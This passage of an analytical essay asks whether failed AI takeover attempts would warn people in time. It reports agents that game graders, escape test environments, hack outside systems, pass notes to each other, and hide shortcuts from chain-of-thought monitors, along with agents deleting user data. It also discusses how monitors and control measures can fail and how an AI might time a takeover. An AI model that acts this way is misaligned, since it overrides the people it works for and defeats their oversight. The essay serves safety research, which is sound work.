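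If people keep weak AIs content enough to wait, the first AI to attack may be one that can win, with no warning shot beforehand. Carlsmith points out that if takeover is very easy, an AI has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a route that avoids the acts it objects to. Redwood Research and Forethought therefore want to pay AIs for revealing that they are misaligned, as well as for behaving well. A confession would give people much of the information in a warning shot without the damage.

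### How titotal answers the objections

titotal concedes that the argument fails if AI improves so fast that it goes from harmless to overwhelming before a weaker system can attack. titotal considers such a jump extremely unlikely, and adds that weaker AIs might attack before the jump begins. The second point helps only if those AIs already want to take over and think they have some chance.

Even without a sudden jump, a capable AI can be the first to attack. titotal considers a case where takeover is so hard that even foolish AIs expect to need decades. Developers release AIs over 50 years, during which the preparation needed falls from 100 years to one and the standard deviation falls from 10 years to a tenth of a year. The early AIs are still preparing when the last ones arrive, and the first attack comes from an AI that is ready. If the earliest AIs need 70 years instead of 100, the first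 attack is premature again.

titotal finds the version in which the AIs win unlikely, and takes comfort in the fact that people would have decades to uncover the plots. But the simulation gives the same result if every figure is 10 times smaller. Developers then release the AIs over five years, and the preparation needed falls from 10 years to about five weeks. The main differences from titotal's second simulation are that the last AIs need much less time and that the earliest estimates have a standard deviation of one year instead of three. So a capable AI could attack first within a few years, if early AIs are only moderately wrong about how long they need and later ones improve quickly.

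Another objection is that the AIs might cooperate and restrain their hastier members. titotal expects mistrust to break up such alliances anyway, and adds that irrational members would increase the mistrust. People might also notice if an alliance began destroying its irrational members, titotal argues. This reply is weaker if the AIs are copies of one model.

There might also be only a few AIs capable of plotting. titotal doubts it, especially if each version counts separately, since a premature attack by one version could get the company shut down before it built a better one. But many running copies don't necessarily provide many independent estimates. A world with a million copies of three similar models may be closer to titotal's group of three than to the one of 1,000.

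Cautious AIs might wait until they were 99.999 per cent sure of winning. titotal accepts that some would, but sees no reason why all should, and an AI that waits too long risks discovery or defeat by a rival. An AI that valued victory enough would attack even with a one-in-a-million chance of success. This is a good reply if caution varies a lot between AIs, but if their level of caution comes from shared training, they may all be cautious or all reckless.

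A smarter AI might also reason that if it is the first to think it is ready, it has probably overestimated its chances. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Experienced bidders therefore lower their bids, and an AI could delay its attack for the same reason. But if there are many independent AIs, only one has to overlook this for an attempt to come too early.

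The last objection is that the first attack may be so feeble that people conclude rogue AIs are harmless, since the AI that is worst at judging its chances may also be bad at attacking. titotal thinks that this could happen if there were only a few rogue AIs, but that people would understand the danger after a series of increasingly strong attacks.

That series depends on the AIs attacking at different times. If their estimates are independent, the first attack in titotal's original simulation comes on average 6.5 years before the typical AI is ready to strike. If the AIs think more alike, sharing 90 per cent of the variance, the gap shrinks to about two years. The simulations therefore give some reason to expect the first attempt before most plotters are ready. They don't model people, so they can't show whether anyone would use the intervening time well.

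## What developers and later AI systems learn from a failed attempt

A failed takeover attempt alerts people to the danger and lets them fix whatever allowed it, but later AI systems may also learn from the failure. If these systems learn more from it than people do, the next attempt is more likely to succeed. The conspiracy objection leaves out this possibility by assuming that a failure makes people safer.

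### Twenty attempts

Suppose the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, AIs keep trying, and each failure multiplies the chance of success by a factor r. Attempt k then succeeds with probability p_k = 0.01 × r^(k − 1), and the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_n).

| After each failure, the chance of success | Chance on the 20th attempt | At least one success in 20 attempts | At least one success in 100 attempts |
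|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by a tenth (r = 0.9) | 0.1 per cent | 8 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Stays the same (r = 1) | 1 per cent | 18 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Rises by a tenth (r = 1.1) | 6 per cent | 44 per cent | Practically certain |

Suppose the first attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. If that chance falls by a tenth with each later attempt, the total chance that any attempt succeeds never gets above about 10 per cent, however many there are. If the chance per attempt stays the same or rises, some attempt eventually succeeds. Let r be the chance of success on one attempt divided by the chance on the attempt before it. It depends on what both people and AIs learn from each failure. If people's fixes cut the chance by 20 per cent and the AIs' gains raise it by 20 per cent, r is 0.96 and the chance slowly falls. If the AIs' gains raise it by 30 per cent instead, r is 1.04 and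 the chance slowly rises.

After five attempts, the chance of at least one success is 4, 5 or 6 per cent in the three cases. All five attempts would probably fail in any of them, so people could not tell early on which case they were in, and a short run of failures would not show that they were winning.

The model leaves out growth in AI capabilities, which raises the risk, and people's ability to reduce the number of attempts, which lowers it. New AI systems are more capable than old ones, so r can be above 1 even when people learn well from past failures and AIs learn nothing from them. A developer that responds to a failure by running fewer dangerous systems, or by stopping for a while, might face five attempts instead of 20.

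### How later AIs can learn from failures they never experienced

A later AI can read about a failed attempt. Developers train models on large amounts of internet text, so next year's models will probably know about this year's incidents unless someone removes the accounts from the training data. OpenAI, for example, has published which weaknesses its agents exploited in July 2026, which monitors would have caught them, and how quickly its staff must now respond to an alert. Outsiders need this information to judge the company and protect their own systems, but it would also help an AI planning something similar. Filtering the training data would help only partly, because a model with internet access can look up the accounts.

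Public information can also mislead an AI. The July agents read the paper describing their test and drew the wrong conclusion about how OpenAI would grade them. A developer can make such mistakes more likely by publishing what happened while keeping some of its current safeguards secret.

Later AIs might mainly learn to be patient. Even the most overconfident models, which titotal expects to attack first, might wait if all later models had read about the same disastrous attempt. Waiting would reduce the number of attempts but make the next one more likely to succeed. No experiment has tested this.

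AIs can also leave behind material that other AIs later use. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent saved a note or file for its own later use. Other agents found it and started using the same place to communicate. One agent broke into an application on Modal, another cloud platform, to look for a solution to its task that an earlier agent's run might have left there. It found no solution, but it gained a base for later attacks.

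This way of passing on lessons is the easiest for developers to block, because they can delete notes and isolate agents from each other. Removing what a model has already learned in training is much harder. Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a score, strengthens whatever earned a high score. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software package. The agent found an unknown weakness in the testing interface, used it to copy the original package, and got a high reward. Over a training run that contributed to the main model in the July attack, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code and probed the limits of their tools. OpenAI found that the training then reinforced this behaviour.

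Training would not reward a failed takeover, so later models would not learn to repeat it that way. But the smaller skills it required, such as finding credentials or getting around a network restriction, may have earned rewards many times in ordinary tasks. Later models could learn those skills without any memory of the attempt.

### When training removes only what people detect

Developers usually respond to misbehaviour by training the model not to repeat it, but they can only train against what they detect. Suppose a model cheats openly 90 times and secretly 10 times in 1,000 tasks. The developer detects 90 per cent of the open cheating and 10 per cent of the secret cheating, and each round of training removes exactly the kinds the developer detected.

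| | Open cheating | Secret cheating | Cases the developer detects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 82 |
| After one round | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| After two rounds | 0.9 | 8.1 | 1.6 |

The training reduces total cheating by 91 per cent, but the cases that the developer detects fall by 98 per cent, and nine-tenths of the remaining cheating is secret. The developer will therefore think the model is better than it is.

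A real case at Google turned out worse than this example. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's chain of thought. The run was small and did not contribute to any model that Google released. Words related to cheating became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its answers that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

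If the features in the answers are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have seen a great improvement while the cheating got worse. A careful reader of the reasoning would still have found most of the shortcuts, though a smaller share than before.

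Google also had a comparable run in which the training process no longer had access to the model's reasoning, and mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning cheating in the other run. Google cites the case to explain why it avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

The model could have produced this result without intending to deceive Google. Some of its reasoning happened to leave out the words that drew a penalty, and training made that kind of reasoning more common. Antibiotics make resistant bacteria more common in the same way. To hide on purpose, a model would have to understand that it is being watched, expect to lose something if it gets caught, and change its behaviour for that reason.

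One way to tell whether a model cheats out of habit or strategy is to change what it believes about oversight and see whether its behaviour changes. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's willingness to cheat on a task depended on whether it thought anyone was overseeing it, how capable it thought the grader was, and whether it could get partial credit. A fixed habit would not change with beliefs like these, so at least some cheating by current models is strategic. In its research on what it calls metagaming, OpenAI found that models were reasoning more about how people grade or oversee them. OpenAI does not consider this reasoning harmful in itself, but notes that a model needs it to get around monitoring and that it may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

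Developers need different tests for the two kinds of hiding. A model that leaves things out only from habit will probably do so in tests too, and developers can catch it by comparing what it writes with what it does. A model that hides on purpose may behave perfectly in any test it recognises. But selection is a danger even with models too weak to plot, and the Google case shows that developers can cause it by accident.

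Developers may also not know how well a model can hide. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over what appears in its chain of thought than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet.

### Whether early lessons carry over

People learn from failures too, and Barak expects those lessons to carry over from one model to the next. In the discussion under his post, he described a long series of problems, each slightly harder than the last, between stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make drugs and stopping a takeover. In hacking, for example, he expects noticeable gaps between a model that matches a top expert, one that matches a top team and one that matches the most capable governments. At each stage, researchers could see which alignment methods still worked, and they would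 have better AI tools.

He also doesn't believe that a method could work one day and fail completely after a single long run like Sable's. He thinks that if superintelligence needs a completely different approach from today's, people should expect it later and worry less about present systems.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that every test takes place before an AI is able to take over, but its behaviour matters most once it can. An AI that correctly sees no realistic way to succeed has little reason to try, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do with a real opportunity. Gradual progress doesn't remove this difference, because at some point an AI, or a group of them, will have that opportunity for the first time. Researchers could stage a fake opportunity or try to read the AI's thoughts, but they would be relying on a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more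 capable, and they couldn't fully test that theory until a mistake could kill everyone.

Even if this argument is right, developers could still learn from early failures. One participant in the discussion replied that the two situations may be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The argument shows that developers will have to generalise from one situation to the other, but not how likely they are to get it wrong.

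Whether the lessons carry over can matter more than better testing. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that they do. Suppose also that an AI that passes every test has a 99 per cent chance of being safe once it could win if the lessons carry over, and a 20 per cent chance if they don't. Overall, the AI has about a 75 per cent chance of being safe (0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.2). If better testing raised the 99 per cent to 99.9, the total would rise by less than one percentage point. If the chance that the lessons carry over rose from 70 to 90 per cent, the total would rise to about 91 per cent.

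Barak's series of models can provide some evidence about that chance, because each new generation tests whether methods developed on older ones still work. If a method has survived 10 such changes, a simple rule of thumb called Laplace's rule of succession gives it an 11 in 12 chance of surviving the next. But the rule applies only if the next change is like the previous ones, and Yudkowsky and Soares deny that the change that matters most will be.

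The 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* defends their side with cases from spaceflight and war. NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to fail. Its engineers had expected something to go wrong, so they had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982, they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction. A mistake can break the means of fixing it, which for AI would be the monitors, the retraining process and the off switch.

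The Mars Observer probe is a closer analogy for the argument about testing. NASA lost contact with it in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapour leaked through a valve during the 11-month flight, built up in the pipes and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests in a vacuum chamber on Earth could not fully reproduce 11 months without gravity. The engineers understood the relevant physics far better than anyone understands how an AI model works.

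The essay's other main case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began building in 1929 based on what it had learned from the First World War. French planners left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought an invading army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through, leaving time to move up their own troops. In May 1940, Germany came through the Ardennes and France fell. France had won and lost many smaller fights, but it could not restart the war using what it learned from the invasion. The essay uses this case to answer people who say that developers will get many tries at alignment. It argues that being able to recover from many small failures doesn't mean developers could recover if the larger project failed.

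These examples show that such failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how common the failures are, because the essay chose cases that ended badly. Grimes's sample of exposed secrets has the same problem. Engineers have also repaired many machines they could not reach. The French case partly supports Barak, who fears people might "explain away" the failures of AI. The essay mentions that France ignored some of the evidence it needed, from war games in which Germany came through the forest.

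### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

Another participant in the same discussion had a more practical objection to Barak's optimism. They thought people were already seeing bigger and bigger failures and responding with one-off patches that didn't fix the underlying problem. By May 2026, METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to cover their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI also first responded to the July break-in with a patch of this kind, fixing a security hole and restarting the tests.

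OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after the company connected its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped its research models from running code or using tools with internet access until it had checked each kind of work. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI did this partly because of the incident and partly because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross the company's highest danger threshold for hacking.

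The most important change may be a rule about alerts, which addresses the failure much better than another security patch would. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, whereas in June they let the tests continue.

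OpenAI also began to require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That is a serious commitment, but it also gives OpenAI a continuing incentive to monitor less, particularly if competitors don't devote as much computing power to monitoring.

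OpenAI is also changing how it trains models. New graders reward a model for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and new exercises teach agents to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. These changes address causes of the July attack, in which agents spent days on impossible tasks and took orders from each other. But training can still reinforce misconduct that the graders miss, so a drop in the cheating OpenAI's monitors find would not be enough to show that agents have stopped cheating.

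The slowdown was short. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about six weeks after it had stopped the tests. The company had learned enough to change its safeguards, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around the same time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

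A new incident tested the changes later that month, when monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October while it investigated. This response was clearly better than the one in late May, when tests went on for weeks after a similar sighting. But a model had still got through the barriers two months after the worst incident in the company's history, so they had not improved enough. By 23 October, when it published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, OpenAI had stronger containment in place and was resuming its frontier training.

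OpenAI described further safeguards in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains research models without live internet access and automatically pauses the work if one reaches the internet anyway. A tool called Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. If Control Room becomes unavailable, the output of the most capable research models stops too. This is a sensible answer to the Viking problem, because losing the off switch stops the model instead of leaving it beyond control. It would not help against an AI that could make a broken Control Room appear to work.

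OpenAI also has teams of its own models try to escape from their test environments. People can learn from these staged attempts, which do almost no harm, but the model of 20 attempts doesn't include them. If staged attempts teach developers as much as real ones, r can fall below 1 without any further disasters. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the models with the most dangerous aims may not show what they can do in a staged attempt.

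It is harder to judge whether OpenAI has dealt with the causes of the misbehaviour, because the company has done most of the investigating itself. The outside team that studied the July agents' behaviour did not examine how training had produced it. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data. The researchers could then retrain the models without parts of that data to see which parts had caused the problem. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months. In late September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI listed investigations of misalignment incidents among its guidelines and called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal and was still writing the framework.

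Even a good investigation may not settle which lesson to learn. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at Apollo Research, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* that recent incidents look like models seeking reward rather than plotting over a long period. But he pointed out that a model with a real long-term aim could behave exactly the same way. A developer that trained away the reward-seeking might then wrongly believe it had also removed any long-term aim.

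### Responses outside OpenAI

Other companies also had reason to learn from the incident. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's rules about alerts and pauses do not apply to those companies, and OpenAI can change them on its own.

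Before the end of July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed it. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the world lacks the means to slow down the whole industry, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It does not ask for an immediate slowdown. It is about AI systems automating AI research and doesn't mention the attack on Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence that people learned from that attack.

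Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same obstacle, that no single lab can slow down by itself. This is not strictly true, since OpenAI's pauses show that one company can stop some of its work for a couple of weeks, but they don't show that it could stop long enough to solve alignment while its competitors continued.

Politicians have mostly put pressure on the companies. In a letter of 4 September published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI safety called on all the leading labs to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing development. They thought such coordination was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. The letter has no legal force.

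Some legal requirements were already on the way before the attack. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That month, agents were already leaving each other messages on the company's servers. A law that makes a company describe its safety practices can help outsiders notice gaps, but it doesn't ensure that staff recognise a warning.

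OpenAI now supports stricter rules. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it proposes that governments require AI developers, and the companies that run or use their models, to secure the systems they control. On the harder matter of slowing development, it wrote only that it would share concrete proposals "soon". Its proposals to lawmakers are not binding.

California went further in November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which he said the company's agents had escaped from testing environments, EconoTimes reports. The state wants a court order requiring safeguards. OpenAI would find such an order much harder to abandon under competitive pressure than its own policy, but the court would have to grant it first, and it would cover only one company.

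## Harm from side effects and errors, with no plan to harm

OpenAI designed most of its new safeguards to stop agents that break out of their test environments. But an AI can also do serious damage while following its instructions or by making a mistake, and in either case it has nothing to hide. The conspiracy objection leads people to expect a slip that reveals the danger before any harm occurs, though the first visible sign of an accident is often the harm itself.

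An AI may steadily pursue a goal that leaves out something people care about, or it may make errors that serve no goal. A more capable AI pursues an incomplete goal more effectively, which makes the goal more dangerous. A more capable AI should also make fewer errors, but people give it more important work, where each error does more harm.

### Side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made side effects a research problem in its own right. It describes a designer who sets a goal for one task and ignores the rest of the environment. An AI with that goal has no reason to protect anything the designer left out. For example, a cleaning robot scored only on how fast it cleans gains nothing by steering around a vase.

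Amodei and colleagues distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score in an easy way that defeats the purpose of the task. In the July attack, the agents' attempts to fool the grader were reward hacking, and the damage to Hugging Face was a side effect.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a simple test for side effects, based on the puzzle game Sokoban. An agent moves around a small grid and earns its reward only for reaching a goal square. On the way, it may push a box somewhere it can't be moved back from. The researchers keep a separate score, which doesn't affect the agent's reward, and deduct 5 points from it if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner. An agent that maximizes only its reward will therefore push the box into the corner if that is the quickest route to the goal.

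Most of the remedies researchers had proposed by then compared the agent's effects with what would have happened if it had done nothing. That baseline is easy to work out in a small grid, but much harder in a company or a country, where much changes whether or not an AI acts.

### What happens to whatever the goal leaves out

A forgotten vase is a small loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an incomplete goal does more harm than good overall. Their mathematical model makes four main assumptions:

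- People care about a number of features of the world, and more of each is better.
- Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another.
- The AI's goal mentions only some of these features.
- The AI keeps raising its score until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every feature the goal omits ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted feature were above that level, the AI could trade a little of it for more of a feature the goal includes, so the state would not be final.

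Suppose, for example, that people have 10 units to divide among three goods, and they value a split at the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. They start with 1 unit of each of the first two goods and 8 of the third. They tell an AI to raise the value of the first two and forget to mention the third. The AI moves units from the third good to the first two in equal amounts.

| First and second good (each) | Third good | AI's score | Value to people |
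|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 4.5 | 1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The AI's score rises with each row of the table. The value to people also rises at first, because they had too much of the third good, but it peaks at an equal split and then falls below where it started. An AI too weak to get past the middle row would have done only good. Experience with it would give people no reason to suspect its goal, and they might give the same goal to a stronger AI.

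The damage in this example has a limit, since people still have a value of 4.5 even with none of the third good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which there is no limit. For each level of value u, it considers the set of all physically possible states of the world that are worth at least u to people. If this set is compact for every u, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction, then pursuing any incomplete goal eventually pushes value below any given level, provided that an omitted feature can fall low enough. Conversely, if the set is not compact for some u, at least one incomplete goal does not have this effect.

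Roughly, the condition is that pushing the world far enough in one direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. It holds, for example, if people's preferences and the resource limit can each be broken down feature by feature, every unit of a feature uses at least some minimum amount of resources, and additional units add less and less value for the resources they use. The result doesn't depend on how the AI searches for a high score.

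The worked example meets the condition if value is the sum of the logarithms of the three goods instead of their square roots. The value then starts at 2.1 and rises to 3.6 at an equal split. It is −1.4 when only a hundredth of a unit of the third good is left, and it keeps falling without limit as that good runs out, so the third good represents something people cannot live without.

The model's fixed limit on resources is probably its most doubtful assumption, because people hope that AI will make the world richer. Suppose the AI also raised the total from 10 units to 15. With square roots, people would then have a value of 5.5 without any of the third good, the same as from the best split of 10 units. With logarithms, no amount of growth would make up for the loss. The danger of an incomplete goal therefore depends largely on whether people could replace what it leaves out.

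A goal can also go wrong without leaving anything out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that an AI can end up badly misaligned if its reward gives even slight credit for something that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose an AI raises money to build hospitals. It gets 100 points for each hospital, then has to spend 1,000 days on other work before it can start on the next. Its designer also gives it 5 points for each day it has the money in the bank. Building hospitals earns it an average of about 0.1 points a day, while keeping the money forever earns it 5. It will therefore never build a hospital, even though its designer valued a hospital 20 times as highly as a day with money in the bank.

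### Remedies that depend on people keeping up

The simplest remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is to make the AI leave every omitted feature exactly as it was. Any rise in its score is then a real gain for people. But in the example with square roots, the AI would have to leave 8 units in the third good, and the other 2 units are already split in the best way, so the rule would prevent improvement as well as harm, and people would stay at 4.8. The rule is also hard to put into practice, because the designer would have to protect many features without knowing what they are.

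People could instead watch the AI and change its goal at regular intervals. This fails if the AI is wasteful. In the worst case, it destroys a huge amount of a feature left out of its goal for a tiny gain in its score, and people do best to switch it off at once. If the AI never wastes resources like this, they can do much better. At each check, they should set its goal to the features that matter most at the time, meaning those where a little more adds the most value for the resources it uses. At the start of the example, these are the first two goods. Once the third becomes the scarcest, they should add it to the goal.

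The method works only if people can react before the AI goes too far. If the AI moves one unit a day and somebody checks it daily, they will find on the fifth day that the third good has just fallen below the other two, and can change the goal while value is still close to its peak. If the AI moves one unit an hour, the third good will be gone by the time they check. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the AI must not hinder people from changing its goal. An AI with an incomplete goal may have a reason to hinder them, because a new goal would lower its score on the old one.

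Only the two remedies together guarantee the best outcome. At each step, people tell the AI to trade only between the feature that matters most to them at that point and the one that matters least, and to leave everything else alone. In the example, the AI might first even out the first and third goods, which total 9 units, raising the value from 4.8 to 5.2. Evening out the first and second goods next would raise it to 5.4, and further steps would bring it ever closer to the maximum of 5.5. This method needs an AI that can avoid side effects, wastes nothing and accepts constant correction. It also needs people who know what they value at each step, including things they have no good way to measure.

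The last premise of the conspiracy objection, that people notice a problem and act in time, therefore matters just as much when there is no plot. OpenAI took weeks to understand what its agents were doing, which would also have been too slow to stop many side effects in time.

### Errors that serve no goal

An AI that pursues an incomplete goal fails in the same direction every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked how far real AI failures fit this picture. Their research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They gave models the same question many times and split the error in the answers into two parts:

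Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their own average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its failures are pure scatter. Suppose the right answer to a question is 10:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
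|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 half the time, 13 the other half | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 half the time, 13 the other half | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The first two models are equally inaccurate, but only the first behaves as if it had a wrong aim. The actual study used versions of these formulas for multiple-choice questions and computer code.

Hägele and colleagues did most of their work in the summer of 2025, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all now well behind the best. The models fixed bugs in real software and answered questions about science, general knowledge, and matters such as whether they would accept being switched off. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

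On every task, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it gave a different response almost every time. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much more incoherent, although they were about equally accurate. This is good evidence that difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern. But some questions may allow more plausible wrong answers the longer anybody thinks about them, in which case we could infer less about the models from the pattern.

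Model size had no consistent effect on how coherent the errors were. Among the Qwen3 models, larger ones made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as incoherent as those of smaller models or slightly more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves in steps towards the lowest point of a function. As these models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

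Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, the sceptic has more reason to doubt that an AI could carry out a long secret plot, because that requires consistent behaviour over a very long series of actions, where these models were least consistent. But an AI that fails at random can still cause a meltdown without any plot.

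The usual way to reduce variance is to average. When the researchers combined several of o4-mini's answers to a question, the variance shrank in proportion to the number of answers. An agent often can't average real-world actions, such as deleting a database, but it could draw up several plans and compare them before acting, which would catch some errors.

The study is less informative about incomplete goals, because its tasks had clear right answers and the researchers measured against the goal they wanted. As models improve, Hägele and colleagues expect both the scatter and the failure to learn the intended goal to shrink. But they worry that a mistake in choosing that goal, which doesn't shrink, could come to account for most of the remaining error. They therefore recommend more research on badly chosen goals and reward hacking.

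### Whether the measure would catch a rare deliberate act

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, argues that the study's measure of incoherence doesn't show how capable or dangerous a model is, because it is only a ratio. A model that almost never fails counts as highly incoherent if it has very little bias and slightly more variance, while a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also considers the results on model size mixed at best and thinks the small models trained to imitate a procedure provide almost no evidence about superintelligence.

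RobertM's complaint that matters most to the conspiracy objection is that the study more or less assumes there are no deceptive schemers. A defender can answer that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would keep causing the same unwanted result. This answer works if the schemer acts during the tests and acts the same way each time, but a careful schemer might do neither.

The measure would classify a deliberate strategy as a hot mess if a model sabotaged its task 5 per cent of the time, at random to avoid a visible pattern. If sabotage counts as 1 and honest work as 0, the bias² is 0.0025 (0.05²) and the variance is 0.0475 (0.05 × 0.95), so the incoherence is 95 per cent. If the model sabotaged only one task in 1,000, 30 attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of containing no sabotage (0.999^30). If it sabotaged tasks only in a special situation that the tests left out, its behaviour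 there would add nothing to the measured bias.

So the study is reasonable evidence about the ordinary errors of the models it tested, but very weak evidence about rare deliberate acts. In a reply to RobertM, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The researchers later revised both the paper and their summary of it, but kept the main result that errors become less consistent as models reason for longer.

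### What users report

Laboratory questions can't show how often AIs do damage in ordinary use. In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for evidence on X (formerly Twitter). They searched for posts that mentioned AI together with words for deception, misbehaviour or shock, and that included a picture or a link to a chatbot conversation.

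| Stage, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a quick check by a cheap AI model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 698 |

On 52 test posts, the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with the consensus of two human experts slightly better than the experts agreed with each other. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, with an innocent explanation less likely. Three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5, only one scored 8, and none scored 9.

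The number of incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of posts that passed the quick check rose only 1.7 times. People may have been using agents more, or posting better evidence. Shaffer Shane and colleagues can't tell which, because nobody outside the AI companies knows how many conversations went well. The title of their study also overstates what they counted. The 698 incidents include misaligned behaviour that was not covert and covert behaviour that was not misaligned, so not all of them were cases of scheming.

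In the incident that scored 8, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. It acted openly, and its owner's instructions had not called for this.

Most of the harm was small or easy to repair. The worse cases included these:

- Google's coding tool Antigravity, asked to clear a cache, deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs and work for clients.
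- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that, and the token's price fell by 60 per cent.
- Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon used internally, decided to delete and rebuild part of a system, which caused a 13-hour outage at the company's cloud business.
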